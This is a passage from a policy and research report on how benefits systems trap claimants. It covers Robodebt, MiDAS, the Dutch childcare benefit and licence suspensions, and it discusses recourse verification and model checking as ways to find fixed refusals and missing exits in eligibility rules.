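- The applicant had booked an interview.

A coded rule could apply this test on day 30, but only if the phone records are linked to the case file. Missouri's interview line already asked callers for a case number or a Social Security number and date of birth, so linking the two should be feasible. Some attempts would still be missing from the file. Andrew Dallas, a plaintiff with epilepsy, called the department's information line about ten times in three days and at least three times could not get past the opening menu. The system would have to match those calls by phone number. Dallas had also written "Please help!" on a form about a year earlier, but the department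 kept no log of requests for disability accommodations.

The log should describe events in terms that don't let an agency make its results look better by renaming them. In 2023 Missouri changed the message callers heard when the queue was full and began counting those callers as "redirected" instead of "deflected", although they still could not reach a worker.

Even a complete log would miss people who never learned that they had to act. An agency could find some of them by phoning a random sample of people whose cases it had closed and asking whether they knew about the deadline and whether they still needed the benefit.

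### Do burdens screen out people with less need?

Some economists argue that a moderate ordeal, such as a long form or a queue, can direct help to those who need it most, because a hungry person will spend two hours on hold for food aid and someone who barely needs it will not. This works only if the ordeal is no harder for people in greater need.

People in greater need often find administrative requirements harder to meet. In the survey by Roll and colleagues, 29 percent of people with a chronic illness reported a compliance burden in Medicaid, compared with 19 percent of those without one. People who were least confident of affording food were also more likely to report problems with SNAP, though losing SNAP could itself have made food harder to afford. Similar reverse causation is less plausible for chronic illness, because paperwork rarely causes it. The survey measured difficulty but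 not who gave up, and it found no statistically significant differences by income.

Some people who drop out have less need. McIntyre and colleagues cite a late-2023 survey in four states in which nearly half of the low-income adults who left Medicaid became uninsured, so the rest presumably had other insurance. An analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told Fortune that part of the recent fall in SNAP use is a natural decline from its pandemic peak. But the Missouri Budget Project found that children and disabled adults made up nearly half of the fall in Missouri between October 2025 and February 2026, although the state's new time limit applied to able-bodied adults. The group cautions that it is too early to be sure why.

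The evidence suggests that burdens remove a mixture of people, including many who qualify and need help. An agency can often identify people with other insurance by checking its data, without making everyone else wait. Missouri's system also failed by the standard used to justify ordeals, which treats persistence as a sign of need. Holmes spent more than three and a half hours on hold in two days, and the software denied her application anyway.

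## Penalties that remove the means to comply

Mary Holmes lost food aid because she could not reach the office that had to interview her. A self-defeating penalty can shut someone out more directly, by making them less able to meet the demand it enforces. For example, a driver loses his licence over a fine and then cannot earn the money to pay it.

A penalty can be harsh without being self-defeating. Suppose a delivery driver can spare $s$ dollars a month after rent and food, owes $D$ dollars, and pays $f$ dollars a month in late fees. If $s$ is greater than $f$, the number of months he needs to clear the debt is

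$$\frac{D}{s - f}$$

Otherwise he never clears it. The figures in the table are invented, and the last two debts include a $100 fee for getting the licence back.

| What happens | He can spare | He owes | Monthly late fee | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $600 fine | $100 | $600 | None | 6 months |
| An $1,800 fine | $100 | $1,800 | None | 18 months |
| A $600 fine, then suspension; he finds worse-paid work on a bus route | $40 | $700 | $20 | 35 months |
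| A $600 fine, then suspension; he finds no other work | $0 | $700 | $20 | Never |

The $1,800 fine is harsh, but he can pay it. Suspending his licence is self-defeating in both of the last two rows because it leaves him less money to pay the fine. The suspension traps him if he finds no other work, and even if he does, 35 months without a licence may be too long. He could drive anyway, but that would be illegal, and another ticket would add to his debt.

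### Driving licences and unpaid fines

Many US states have suspended driving licences when people failed to pay fines or missed a court date. Advocates estimated that 11 million people had lost their licences this way, according to Good Morning America, but the estimate is several years old and no official national count exists. MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, notes that suspension often affects people who already had trouble paying, and then limits their ability to earn what they owe. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Living in Suspension* reports the same problem in a survey and interviews in Chicago, with some people never able to pay off the debt.

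Fed Communities, a Federal Reserve publication, reports that in an Ohio survey of people with debt-related licence suspensions, 64 percent said they would need more than $1,000 to resolve them, and 90 percent were struggling to pay. It also cites a study that associated such suspensions with a median earnings loss of $12,700 a year. That figure may overstate the effect of losing a licence, because some people stop paying fines after they lose a job, so part of the lost income came before the suspension.

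Changes in state law provide a better test. In *New Working Paper on the Impact of Debt-Based License Suspension Reform*, Apel and Chien (2025) rated 24 reforms that states enacted between 2016 and 2023. They used monthly survey data to compare changes in employment in states that reformed with changes elsewhere (difference-in-differences). According to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, comprehensive reforms were followed by a 2.2 percent relative gain in the employment rate, which built up over two and a half years. Limited reforms and reforms that covered only missed court dates had no significant effect.

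The direction of this result fits the loop, but its size is hard to believe. If 60 percent of adults work, a 2.2 percent gain means about 13 more workers for every 1,000 adults. The advocates' estimate of 11 million suspensions is about 42 for every 1,000 adults. Reform would have had to bring nearly a third of all suspended drivers into work, although many presumably had jobs already. States that passed strong reforms may also have differed in other ways that raised employment, especially during the recovery from the pandemic.

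Natural experiments have found that criminal fines, which courts often enforce by threatening to suspend driving licences, have almost no long-run effect on average earnings. Those averages include everyone who paid on time, so they are consistent with serious harm to a minority, but not with a loop that traps most people who are fined.

A direct test would follow the earnings and payments of drivers who lost their licences more or less by chance. In *Escaping the long arm of the law?*, Mughan and Carroll (2021) studied later traffic tickets in a setting where suspension for non-payment was as good as random. Researchers could use the same design for this test.

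### Robodebt and the missing payslips

From about July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. It spread each person's income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then earned nothing and claimed benefits from January to June. If her employer's record covered the whole year, the calculation would show income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. Centrelink would then treat her as owing a debt unless she could show otherwise.

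She could clear the debt by proving what she had really earned. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Ombudsman, explains how the agency made this harder. It stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers and left claimants to get them instead. Some debts went back to 2010, but the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Claimants had 21 days to respond, and some letters went to old addresses. If a claimant didn't reply, the system could automatically add a 10 percent recovery fee.

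A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H stopped working for a business in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole financial year. Centrelink said she owed A$5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract, but could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. A debt collector demanded immediate payment while her case was unresolved, and an official told her that without payslips there was nothing she could do. Her Centrelink file already contained a note from December 2010 in which the employer confirmed the date she had left. A manual reassessment in January 2017 reduced her debt to zero.

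Someone whose employer had vanished could not meet the demand for payslips. Banks may charge a fee for old statements that could serve as a substitute, and the government was collecting money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, which could make that fee harder to pay.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Glenn found that the 20 percent error rate critics often cited was the share of people who turned out to have no debt after explaining a discrepancy, not the rate of mistakes in the debts Centrelink went on to raise. No single error rate exists, because some people did owe money once officials recalculated their debts from actual earnings.

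The government paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for registered claimants. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts their number at about 125,000. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without submitting evidence, or seek more by proving their losses. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* reports that payments are expected to start at the end of 2026, and that the government will not take them to recover other debts or count them as income for benefits. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028.

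### The Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch parents who work can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority cut off parents it suspected of fraud or mistakes, and ordered many to repay large sums. Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with bias:

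- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too broad a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They saw that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- They refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Losing the benefit could leave a parent without the childcare that allowed her to work, just when she needed wages to repay the debt. The compensation scheme now counts lost income and the cost of replacement childcare as losses.

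Some parents lost their remaining way out of debt when the authority labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, because it then refused them payment plans based on what they could afford. Suppose a mother owes €12,000 and can spare €100 a month. She could keep up with payments of €100, but if the authority demands €500, she defaults in the first month, however willing she is to pay.

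No reliable error rate exists for these decisions, partly because records are poor. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The minister responsible rejected this claim. One disputed question is whether officials had written to parents before stopping their benefit. According to the ministry, its mailing log records only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. The government will not reassess the cases, because that would require hearing every parent again and would cause great anxiety.

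Officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Payments average €40,400 and total just over €1.7 billion, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. The government has also cancelled public debts and paid private arrears for nearly all those with debt problems from that period, according to answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer).

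Parents with larger losses are still waiting. By June 1, 2026, more than 20,000 had claimed additional damages, and the ministry expects about 26,000 claims in all. It wants to settle them by the end of 2027 and says the original procedure would have taken another 10 to 20 years. MijnHerstel, one of the procedures that replaced it, produced about 75 signed settlements in its first six months.

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

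Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in a fraud case the software compared claimants' records with wages that employers had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it generated a questionnaire. It could then decide the case with a logic tree, issue a notice and begin collection, though staff could also perform any of these three steps.

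State law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission that led to an overpayment. But according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software could find fraud simply because a claimant had not returned the questionnaire. It therefore did not distinguish people who had never seen the questionnaire from people who were hiding something. Even claimants who read the forms might not have understood that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately inform people of the accusation.

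Michigan Public (2015) reported that the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Someone who had received $1,000 too much owed at least $5,000. If she could spare $100 a month, repayment would take more than four years, instead of ten months without the fraud finding. The agency could take tax refunds and part of her wages. University of Michigan (2024) says the accusations also disrupted people's job searches, but doesn't estimate how often. Such disruption would make the penalty self-defeating in the same way as a suspended licence.

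The best error rates come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
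| Both together | 62,784 | About 70% |

A widely quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Some later accounts wrongly apply it to every case. A reversal does not mean that the claimant owed nothing. The state said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

The state's review covered cases involving 49,910 people and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers say more than 3,000 people could share in it (Pitt Law, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number of people eligible (State of Michigan,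 *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

Michigan also made some people repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for them.

### What the software caused

Australian officials used the Robodebt method before they automated it. Glenn reports that staff applied it by hand to 100,000 discrepancies from July 2015. With software, Centrelink expected to handle 783,000 cases in 2016–17, up from about 20,000 a year. It saved staff work partly by making claimants collect the evidence.

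The law based benefits on what a person had actually earned each fortnight and did not require averaging. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. The Federal Court's judgment recounts this history, drawing on the inquiry by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The 10 percent fee was set by law, with an exemption for anyone who had a reasonable excuse, but the software charged it to people who had never had a fair chance to give one.

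Michigan law set the fourfold penalty but required intent. Officials approved rules that treated silence as intent, and the software applied them without anyone reading the file. The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators caught some mistakes, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. But investigators could still reach wrong decisions by following a bad rule. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72 percent of reversals among cases with some staff involvement concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

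Software probably mattered least in the Netherlands. A risk-scoring model helped choose which applications to check, but the ministry's five criteria mostly describe how officials treated parents afterwards. Until 2019, Dutch courts also accepted that a parent could have to repay everything because of a small failure. Better software would not have changed that reading of the law, but it could have shown officials how many families could not pay.

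### Warning signs in the files

An AI administrator could have calculated most of the following warning signs from information the agencies held.

| Warning sign | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged income | The wage calculation and the weeks the person claimed | Robodebt; 72 percent of the Michigan reversals with staff involvement |
| Contrary evidence on file | The reason for the debt and all earlier or late documents | Ms H; late documents in 7.5 percent of the same reversals |
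| Proof too old to expect | The age of the records demanded and how long people had to keep them | Robodebt payslips |
| No sign that a notice arrived | The address used, the last confirmed contact and any reply | An Australian whose letters went to her parents' old address for her |
| Silence as the only evidence of intent | The fraud finding and the facts behind it | MiDAS questionnaires |
| Fraud without an overpayment | The fraud finding and a recalculated debt | 5 percent of the same Michigan reversals |
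| Collection during a dispute | The date of the challenge and the date collection began | Ms H |
| A penalty that cuts the ability to pay | What the person can spare before and after | Licence suspensions |

Some checks are easy. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and software can enforce that by comparing two dates. It also recommended that warnings about a claimant's vulnerability never expire automatically. The last check in the table is harder because an agency may know a driver's wages without knowing whether he needs a car to earn them, so it would have to ask him before suspending his licence.

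The Michigan percentages describe only cases that the state reversed, so an agency could not tell from them how often the same signs appear in sound cases, or how many false alarms to expect. To find out, a researcher could run these checks on all 62,784 files in Michigan's review, without showing the system the outcomes, and compare its warnings with the state's conclusions. Those conclusions would be an imperfect standard. For example, when an employer did not supply weekly wages, the agency reversed the finding without learning what the claimant had earned.

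### Penalties and deterrence

The threat of losing a licence probably keeps some drivers paying debts they can afford. But a driver without the money cannot respond to the threat, and suspending his licence leaves him less able to pay. Fed Communities reports that suspending licences does not seem to increase repayment.

Exempting people who cannot pay could encourage others to pretend they can't. An agency can limit this by checking wage records before it suspends a licence, and by keeping the sanction for people who have the money but refuse to pay. It can also impose a severe penalty that still leaves people able to comply. The driver in the first table would find an $1,800 fine very unpleasant, but he could pay it in instalments and keep his job. A hardship clause could cover people who can't afford even instalments. Suspending a dangerous driver's licence is different because its purpose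 is to keep him off the road, not to make him pay.

False accusations weaken deterrence, however severe the penalty. Let $p$ be the chance that the agency penalises someone who commits fraud, $q$ the chance that it penalises someone honest, and $F$ the penalty. By staying honest, a person reduces the expected penalty by

$$(p - q)F$$

Suppose the penalty is $5,000 and the agency catches 60 percent of fraudsters. If it never penalises honest people, honesty saves a claimant $3,000 on average. If it also penalises 20 percent of honest people, honesty saves only $2,000. Halving that error rate would increase the saving to $2,500 without raising the penalty.

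## Predictive models that can never change their answer

Officials can cancel a debt that software wrongly raised, but a record of it may stay in the claimant's file. If a predictive model counts that record against her, her score can keep leading to refusals for years. The score then has the same effect on her as a rule excluding people with an old overpayment, even though no such rule has been written.

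The facts a model uses about a claimant are called features. A feature is actionable if the claimant can change it. For example, she can open a bank account, but she cannot change her age or what happened in 2019. Recourse is the claimant's ability to change the model's decision through actions available to her. If she has no recourse, her prediction is fixed, meaning it stays the same whatever she does.

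An accurate model can still give some people a prediction they can never change. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of a lender that knows only whether an applicant has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both answers can change only from no to yes. The most accurate model for the 150 people in the example refuses anyone with two yeses, which leaves 42 people with no way to change their refusal.

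### Checking one person at a time

Kothari and colleagues devised a test for fixed predictions, which they call recourse verification. It has four steps.

1. State how each feature can change. Some features never change, and others change in only one direction. Some are linked, so an applicant who gains two years of account history must also become two years older.
2. Build the person's reachable set, which here means every combination of features they can get to by permitted changes.
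3. Run the model on every combination in the set.
4. Return "recourse" if any combination gets approval, and "no recourse" if the set is complete and every combination gets a refusal. If the set is incomplete and the program has found only refusals, return "cannot tell".

If $x$ stands for the person's present features and $A(x)$ for the changes open to them, the reachable set is

$$R(x) = \{x + a : a \in A(x)\}$$

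The program builds a reachable set by repeatedly searching for the smallest permitted change it has not yet found, until none is left. The set can become very large, since 20 independent yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. The program saves work by handling unconnected features separately. It requires no information about the model's inner workings, and an agency can reuse the same reachable sets to test a replacement model.

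### An emergency payment with three features

Suppose an agency uses a score to decide who gets an emergency advance on a benefit. The score has three yes-or-no features: a past overpayment ($o$), a verified bank account ($b$) and at least a year of work on record ($w$). A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the score is

$$s = 1 + 2o - b - w$$

The agency refuses anyone who scores 1 or more. A claimant can verify an account or complete a year of work, but nobody can undo an overpayment.

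| Claimant's present features | Scores in the reachable set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 1, 0, 0, −1 | Recourse |
| Overpayment only | 3, 2, 2, 1 | No recourse |
| All three | 1 | No recourse |
| Overpayment only, but the program stops after two combinations | 3, 2 | Cannot tell |

The third claimant has already done everything she can to improve her score. She would have got the advance if not for the overpayment, but telling her so would not show her anything she could do to get it.

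If the agency counted an overpayment as one point instead of two, the second claimant could bring her score down to 0 by verifying an account and completing a year of work. The test would then return "recourse", although a year is far too long to wait for an emergency payment. Like the procedure for tracing documents, the test shows only that a way out exists, so someone still has to check how long it takes.

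### Fixed refusals in consumer credit

Kothari and colleagues tried the test on three credit datasets, with three kinds of model for each. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused applicants whose refusal could never change.

| Data | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (heloc) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
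| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, so a lender could avoid many fixed refusals by choosing XGBoost. The choice is harder on the other two datasets, because the model with the fewest fixed refusals was not the best at ranking applicants.

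These shares depend on what the researchers assumed people could change. In the German data they treated renting a home and doing unskilled work as permanent. Some people do buy homes or learn a trade, so the true share may be lower. They also left out personal obstacles such as illness, and counting those would raise the share.

Tools that tell refused applicants what to change are a poor substitute for this test. Kothari and colleagues found that DiCE, one such tool, suggested changes that were impossible to make to 42.1 percent of the people whom XGBoost refused on the home equity data. For another 42.7 percent it found no changes to suggest, although about half of them had a way to get approval.

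Past outcomes are sometimes enough to tell whether a refused applicant has recourse, without running the model. Suppose 5 percent of all borrowers known to have repaid have features that the applicant could reach. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 5 percent of all the borrowers who repaid, it must approve at least one borrower with reachable features. The applicant has recourse because they could reach those same features and be approved.

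### Finding whole groups with fixed refusals

Checking past applicants for fixed predictions can miss a future applicant whose features differ from everyone's in the data. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, search instead for confined regions, groups in which every possible member has a fixed prediction. Their program, ReVer, describes a region by lower and upper limits on each feature and looks for the largest region in which it can prove that nobody has recourse.

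The emergency payment shows how such a proof works. A claimant with an overpayment scores $3 - b - w$, so to score 0 or less she needs $b + w$ to be at least 3. But neither $b$ nor $w$ can exceed 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for everyone with an overpayment, including people who have never applied. ReVer finds such contradictions with Farkas' lemma, a theorem that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them produces a contradiction.

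Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with a simpler method that checks every person in the training data. They used two of the credit datasets and a set of Twitter accounts for detecting bots, and divided each dataset into groups that shared unchangeable characteristics, such as age. The table gives the share of groups that the simpler method wrongly passed because everyone it checked had recourse, even though some possible member of the group had none.

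| Data | Groups | Wrongly passed | Wrongly passed, with an affected person in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 155 | 37.4% | 1.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Twitter accounts | 20 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The gap between the last two columns matters because a benefits agency with millions of claimants will meet more rare combinations of features than a small test sample contains. Most of the missed credit cases were combinations that nobody in the test data had, though some of these may never occur. The simpler check also missed more real cases when the people in the test data differed from those in the training data. An agency without ReVer could improve the check by testing 100 random combinations in each group. This eliminated the wrong passes in the last two datasets, but 12.3 percent of the home equity groups still passed wrongly.

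ReVer took under five seconds per group on average, but it works only for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. These include logistic regression and many points-based scores. The search would generally be too large for models built from many decision trees.

### A sentencing score in Pennsylvania

ReVer needs the model but no personal records, so outsiders can audit a published score. Lawless and colleagues used it on a Pennsylvania score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The score uses 37 features, including age and gender, and anyone with fewer than 5 points counts as low risk. Even when they let every part of a person's criminal history change, they found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could never get a low-risk rating.

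A person who cannot be rated low risk may still be rated "typical" risk, so *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) overstates this result when it describes it as a prediction that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend. Under Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, low and high ratings both put a note on the sentencing form recommending additional information, while a typical rating leads to no additional recommendation. People in the two groups lose the chance of a low-risk note, but the score does not automatically lengthen their sentences.

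### Sampling when the set is too large

Cheon and colleagues extended the test to features such as income that can take any value, by sampling the reachable set instead of listing it. If every sampled combination gets a refusal, the program can conclude that few combinations would get approval. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent would, it needs 299 refusals in a row, from the formula

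$$n > \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - 0.01)}$$

This is weaker than proof, which matters because a claimant needs only one route to approval. If approval requires ten particular yes-or-no changes, only one combination in 1,024 works, and a sample of 299 would miss it about three times in four. Sampling is therefore a good way to find people who probably have no recourse, but someone should search more carefully for a route before concluding that none exists.

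Cheon and colleagues applied the method to models they trained on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. Of the people the model predicted would be rearrested, 17.3 percent had fixed predictions, even when the test let them clear their arrest history. The researchers then relaxed one limit at a time to find the cause. Most of the fixed predictions disappeared when they let age at release and a label for drug abuse change. An agency could use the same technique to find which feature to drop or reconsider.

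The same problem can arise in newer models that make predictions from example cases supplied with the question, without separate training. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves that such a model may leave some people without recourse if every feature has limits and at least one cannot change. Without limits, everyone would have recourse if they could change even one feature, though that might mean earning an impossible income.

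### When an answer should be fixed

Some fixed answers are legitimate. A 40-year-old cannot qualify for a pension that starts at 67, and a fraudster should not be able to escape detection by superficially changing a claim. Before an agency treats a fixed answer as a fault, it has to decide whether the person should be able to change it.

Fraud scores make this difficult because features that honest people can improve may also be easy to fake. Cheon and colleagues studied this problem with the Twitter data. A model chosen only for accuracy left 60 percent of the predictions they tested open to manipulation. A model that used only features account holders could not change reduced this to zero but did little better than chance. The researchers tested 901 models and found one that was nearly as accurate as the original and left 9.9 percent open to manipulation.

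A benefits agency could stop this kind of manipulation by using only features that claimants can't change, but then no claimant could change their score. It could instead favour features that are hard to fake and that honest claimants can improve, such as wages reported by an employer.

### Limits that differ between people

Verifying a bank account may take one claimant ten minutes and be impossible for another who has no identity document. Kothari and colleagues handle this by including only limits that apply to everyone. Personal limits can shrink a reachable set but never enlarge it, so a finding of "no recourse" still holds for each individual. A finding of "recourse" may be wrong for a particular claimant, so the agency would have to ask her what she can do.

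If officials disagree about what people can change, they can run the test under each set of assumptions. If a claimant has no recourse under any of them, the prediction is fixed regardless of which assumptions are correct.

### Models that change before people can act

A claimant may spend a year improving the features a model uses to assess her, then find that the agency has retrained it. She and others who followed the same advice may have contributed to the change. Suppose people with verified bank accounts have rarely been overpaid, because organised people tend to verify their accounts. If the agency advises everyone to verify their accounts, less organised people will do so without becoming less likely to be overpaid. A retrained model may then give verification less weight.

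*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives a condition under which this danger does not arise. The original and retrained models agree about a person if knowing whether she acted on advice does not help predict her outcome. Advice is safer when following it changes a cause of the outcome, not just a sign of it. For example, helping a claimant report her hours correctly prevents overpayments. An agency could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it replaces the model.

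Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies cases in which places are limited, so recommendations that are sound individually cannot all succeed. This applies to a housing programme with 100 vacancies, but not to a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies.

### Correcting an error

Recourse requires the claimant to change, which is the wrong remedy if the agency made the mistake. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims at a better decision in future, from contesting, which aims to undo a past one. The two usually need different information. A rejected job applicant who learns that another internship would have got him an interview can try to get that experience. If he learns instead that he would have got an interview had he been white, he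 cannot change his race, but he has strong grounds to contest the decision.

In the emergency payment example, the claimant has no recourse if the overpayment really happened. If it came from a false match like those in Robodebt, an appeal could remove the record and lower her score from 3 to 1, and verifying her account would then get her the advance. A test that treats the past as unchangeable would miss this route. An AI administrator should check whether the recorded value of each unchangeable feature is correct before it reports that a claimant has no way out.

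Huang and Grote note that an agency could choose explanations that suit its own interests. They propose letting people try a limited number of changes on the model themselves. A claimant could then remove the disputed overpayment and see whether the decision changes, which would help her decide whether to appeal.

### From credit to benefits and fraud

None of these studies tested a score that decides benefits or flags benefit fraud. The method should work on such scores, because it needs only a list of features, the ways each can change and permission to run the model. The percentages will probably differ, since they varied widely even between credit models trained on the same data.

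Fixed refusals may matter more in benefits than in lending, because a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. Kothari and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can give fixed refusals to very different sets of people, so an applicant whom one lender always refuses may succeed with another.

However, a fraud score often triggers extra checks rather than a refusal. A claimant with a permanently high score will face more paperwork each time, but she is trapped only if the checks require something she cannot supply, as when Ruth Keller's agency wanted a letter from an employer that no longer existed. To find such cases, an agency would have to use recourse verification and also examine what happens after a claimant is flagged, including whether an official can overrule the flag.

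A useful first study would take a fraud score already in use and run the test on past claimants whose investigations found nothing wrong. It could report how many of them had high scores they could never lower, and how many lost benefits because of the extra checks.

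## Checking written rules for missing exits

A fraud score that a claimant cannot lower traps her only if the steps that follow leave her no way through. Agencies write down most of those steps, so once someone has turned the rules into code, a program can search them for missing exits before anyone gets stuck.

### Turning eligibility rules into code

In 1986, researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) connects that work to "rules as code", the practice of writing legislation in machine-readable form while drafting it. Governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have backed rules-as-code programmes since 2020.

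A single rule is often short. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, give an example from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP:

$$\text{gross income} > \text{limit for household size} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not eligible}$$

*Closing the Loop* (2026) observes that statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions. Some legal programming languages, such as Catala, follow the same pattern.

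The income formula applies to a household's facts on one day. Whether a claimant can recover from a refusal depends on what may happen next, so the code also has to include the procedures for notices, deadlines, closures, appeals and new applications.

### How a model checker explores a procedure

The code describes a set of situations and the moves between them, like the monthly model of coverage but without probabilities. Each situation records everything that affects what can happen next, such as whether the deadline has passed. A model checker is a program that explores every situation reachable from the start and tests whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample that shows how. The number of situations can grow exponentially, so the checker can run out of memory, as Pira, Miralvand and Soltani (2014) explain in *Verification of Confliction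 and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking*.

The property to test is that from every situation a claimant can reach, some permitted sequence of moves leads to a decision on the merits. Such a decision settles whether the person qualifies, whichever way it goes. In computation tree logic, a notation for statements about possible futures, the property is

$$\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\;\text{merits}$$

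*Open Answer Set Programming with Guarded Programs* defines the operator EF to mean that the statement after it eventually becomes true on some path, and AG to mean that the statement after it holds everywhere on all paths. EF alone would be too lenient, because it checks only whether a claimant at the start could get a decision. Requiring every path to end in a decision would be too strict, since a claimant can always choose to do nothing.

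A checker can test the property in three steps:

1. Search forwards from the start and list every situation a claimant can reach.
2. Search backwards from the decision on the merits. Add every situation with a move into the set found so far, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
3. Report any situation on the forward list that the backward search did not find.

The forward search resembles the one for identity documents, except that a move can now take something away.

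### A renewal with a deadline

A simplified version of Ruth Keller's case shows the method. The agency asks for a letter from her employer. If the letter arrives by the deadline, an official decides whether she worked enough hours. If it doesn't, software closes the case. She can appeal, but the hearing considers only whether the letter arrived on time. She can also apply again, but the new application must include the letter. The employer may go out of business at any point before she sends the letter.

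These rules produce eight situations. The table shows whether each can still lead to a decision on the merits, under the original rules and under two repaired versions.

| Situation | Moves under the original rules | Original rules | Bank records count until the deadline | Bank records count wherever a letter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal open, employer trading | Send letter; employer closes; deadline passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
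| Renewal open, employer gone | Deadline passes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Case closed, employer trading | Apply with letter; appeal; employer closes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case closed, employer gone | Appeal | No | No | Yes |
| Appeal pending, employer trading | Lose appeal; employer closes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal pending, employer gone | Lose appeal | No | No | Yes |
| Proof under review | Official decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
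| Decision on the merits | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the original rules, the checker could return a path in which the employer closes, the deadline passes, the claimant appeals and loses, and her case is closed again. This path alone does not prove that she is trapped, because another move might have saved her. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) instead treats a counterexample as a part of the model, which can contain many paths. Here that part is a closed set of the three situations in which the employer has gone.

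The result also shows that a claimant is stuck as soon as her employer closes, while her renewal is still open and the agency has time to help. Keller's firm closed before the agency asked for proof, so she was stuck from the first day.

Suppose the agency starts accepting bank records of wages, but only until the renewal deadline. The checker then finds a longer failing path, in which the employer closes and the claimant sends her bank records a day late. If the agency accepts bank records wherever it accepts a letter, including with a new application, all eight situations pass. That fix would still work if appeals had a time limit, because the way out no longer depends on the hearing.

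### Workflows that always finish

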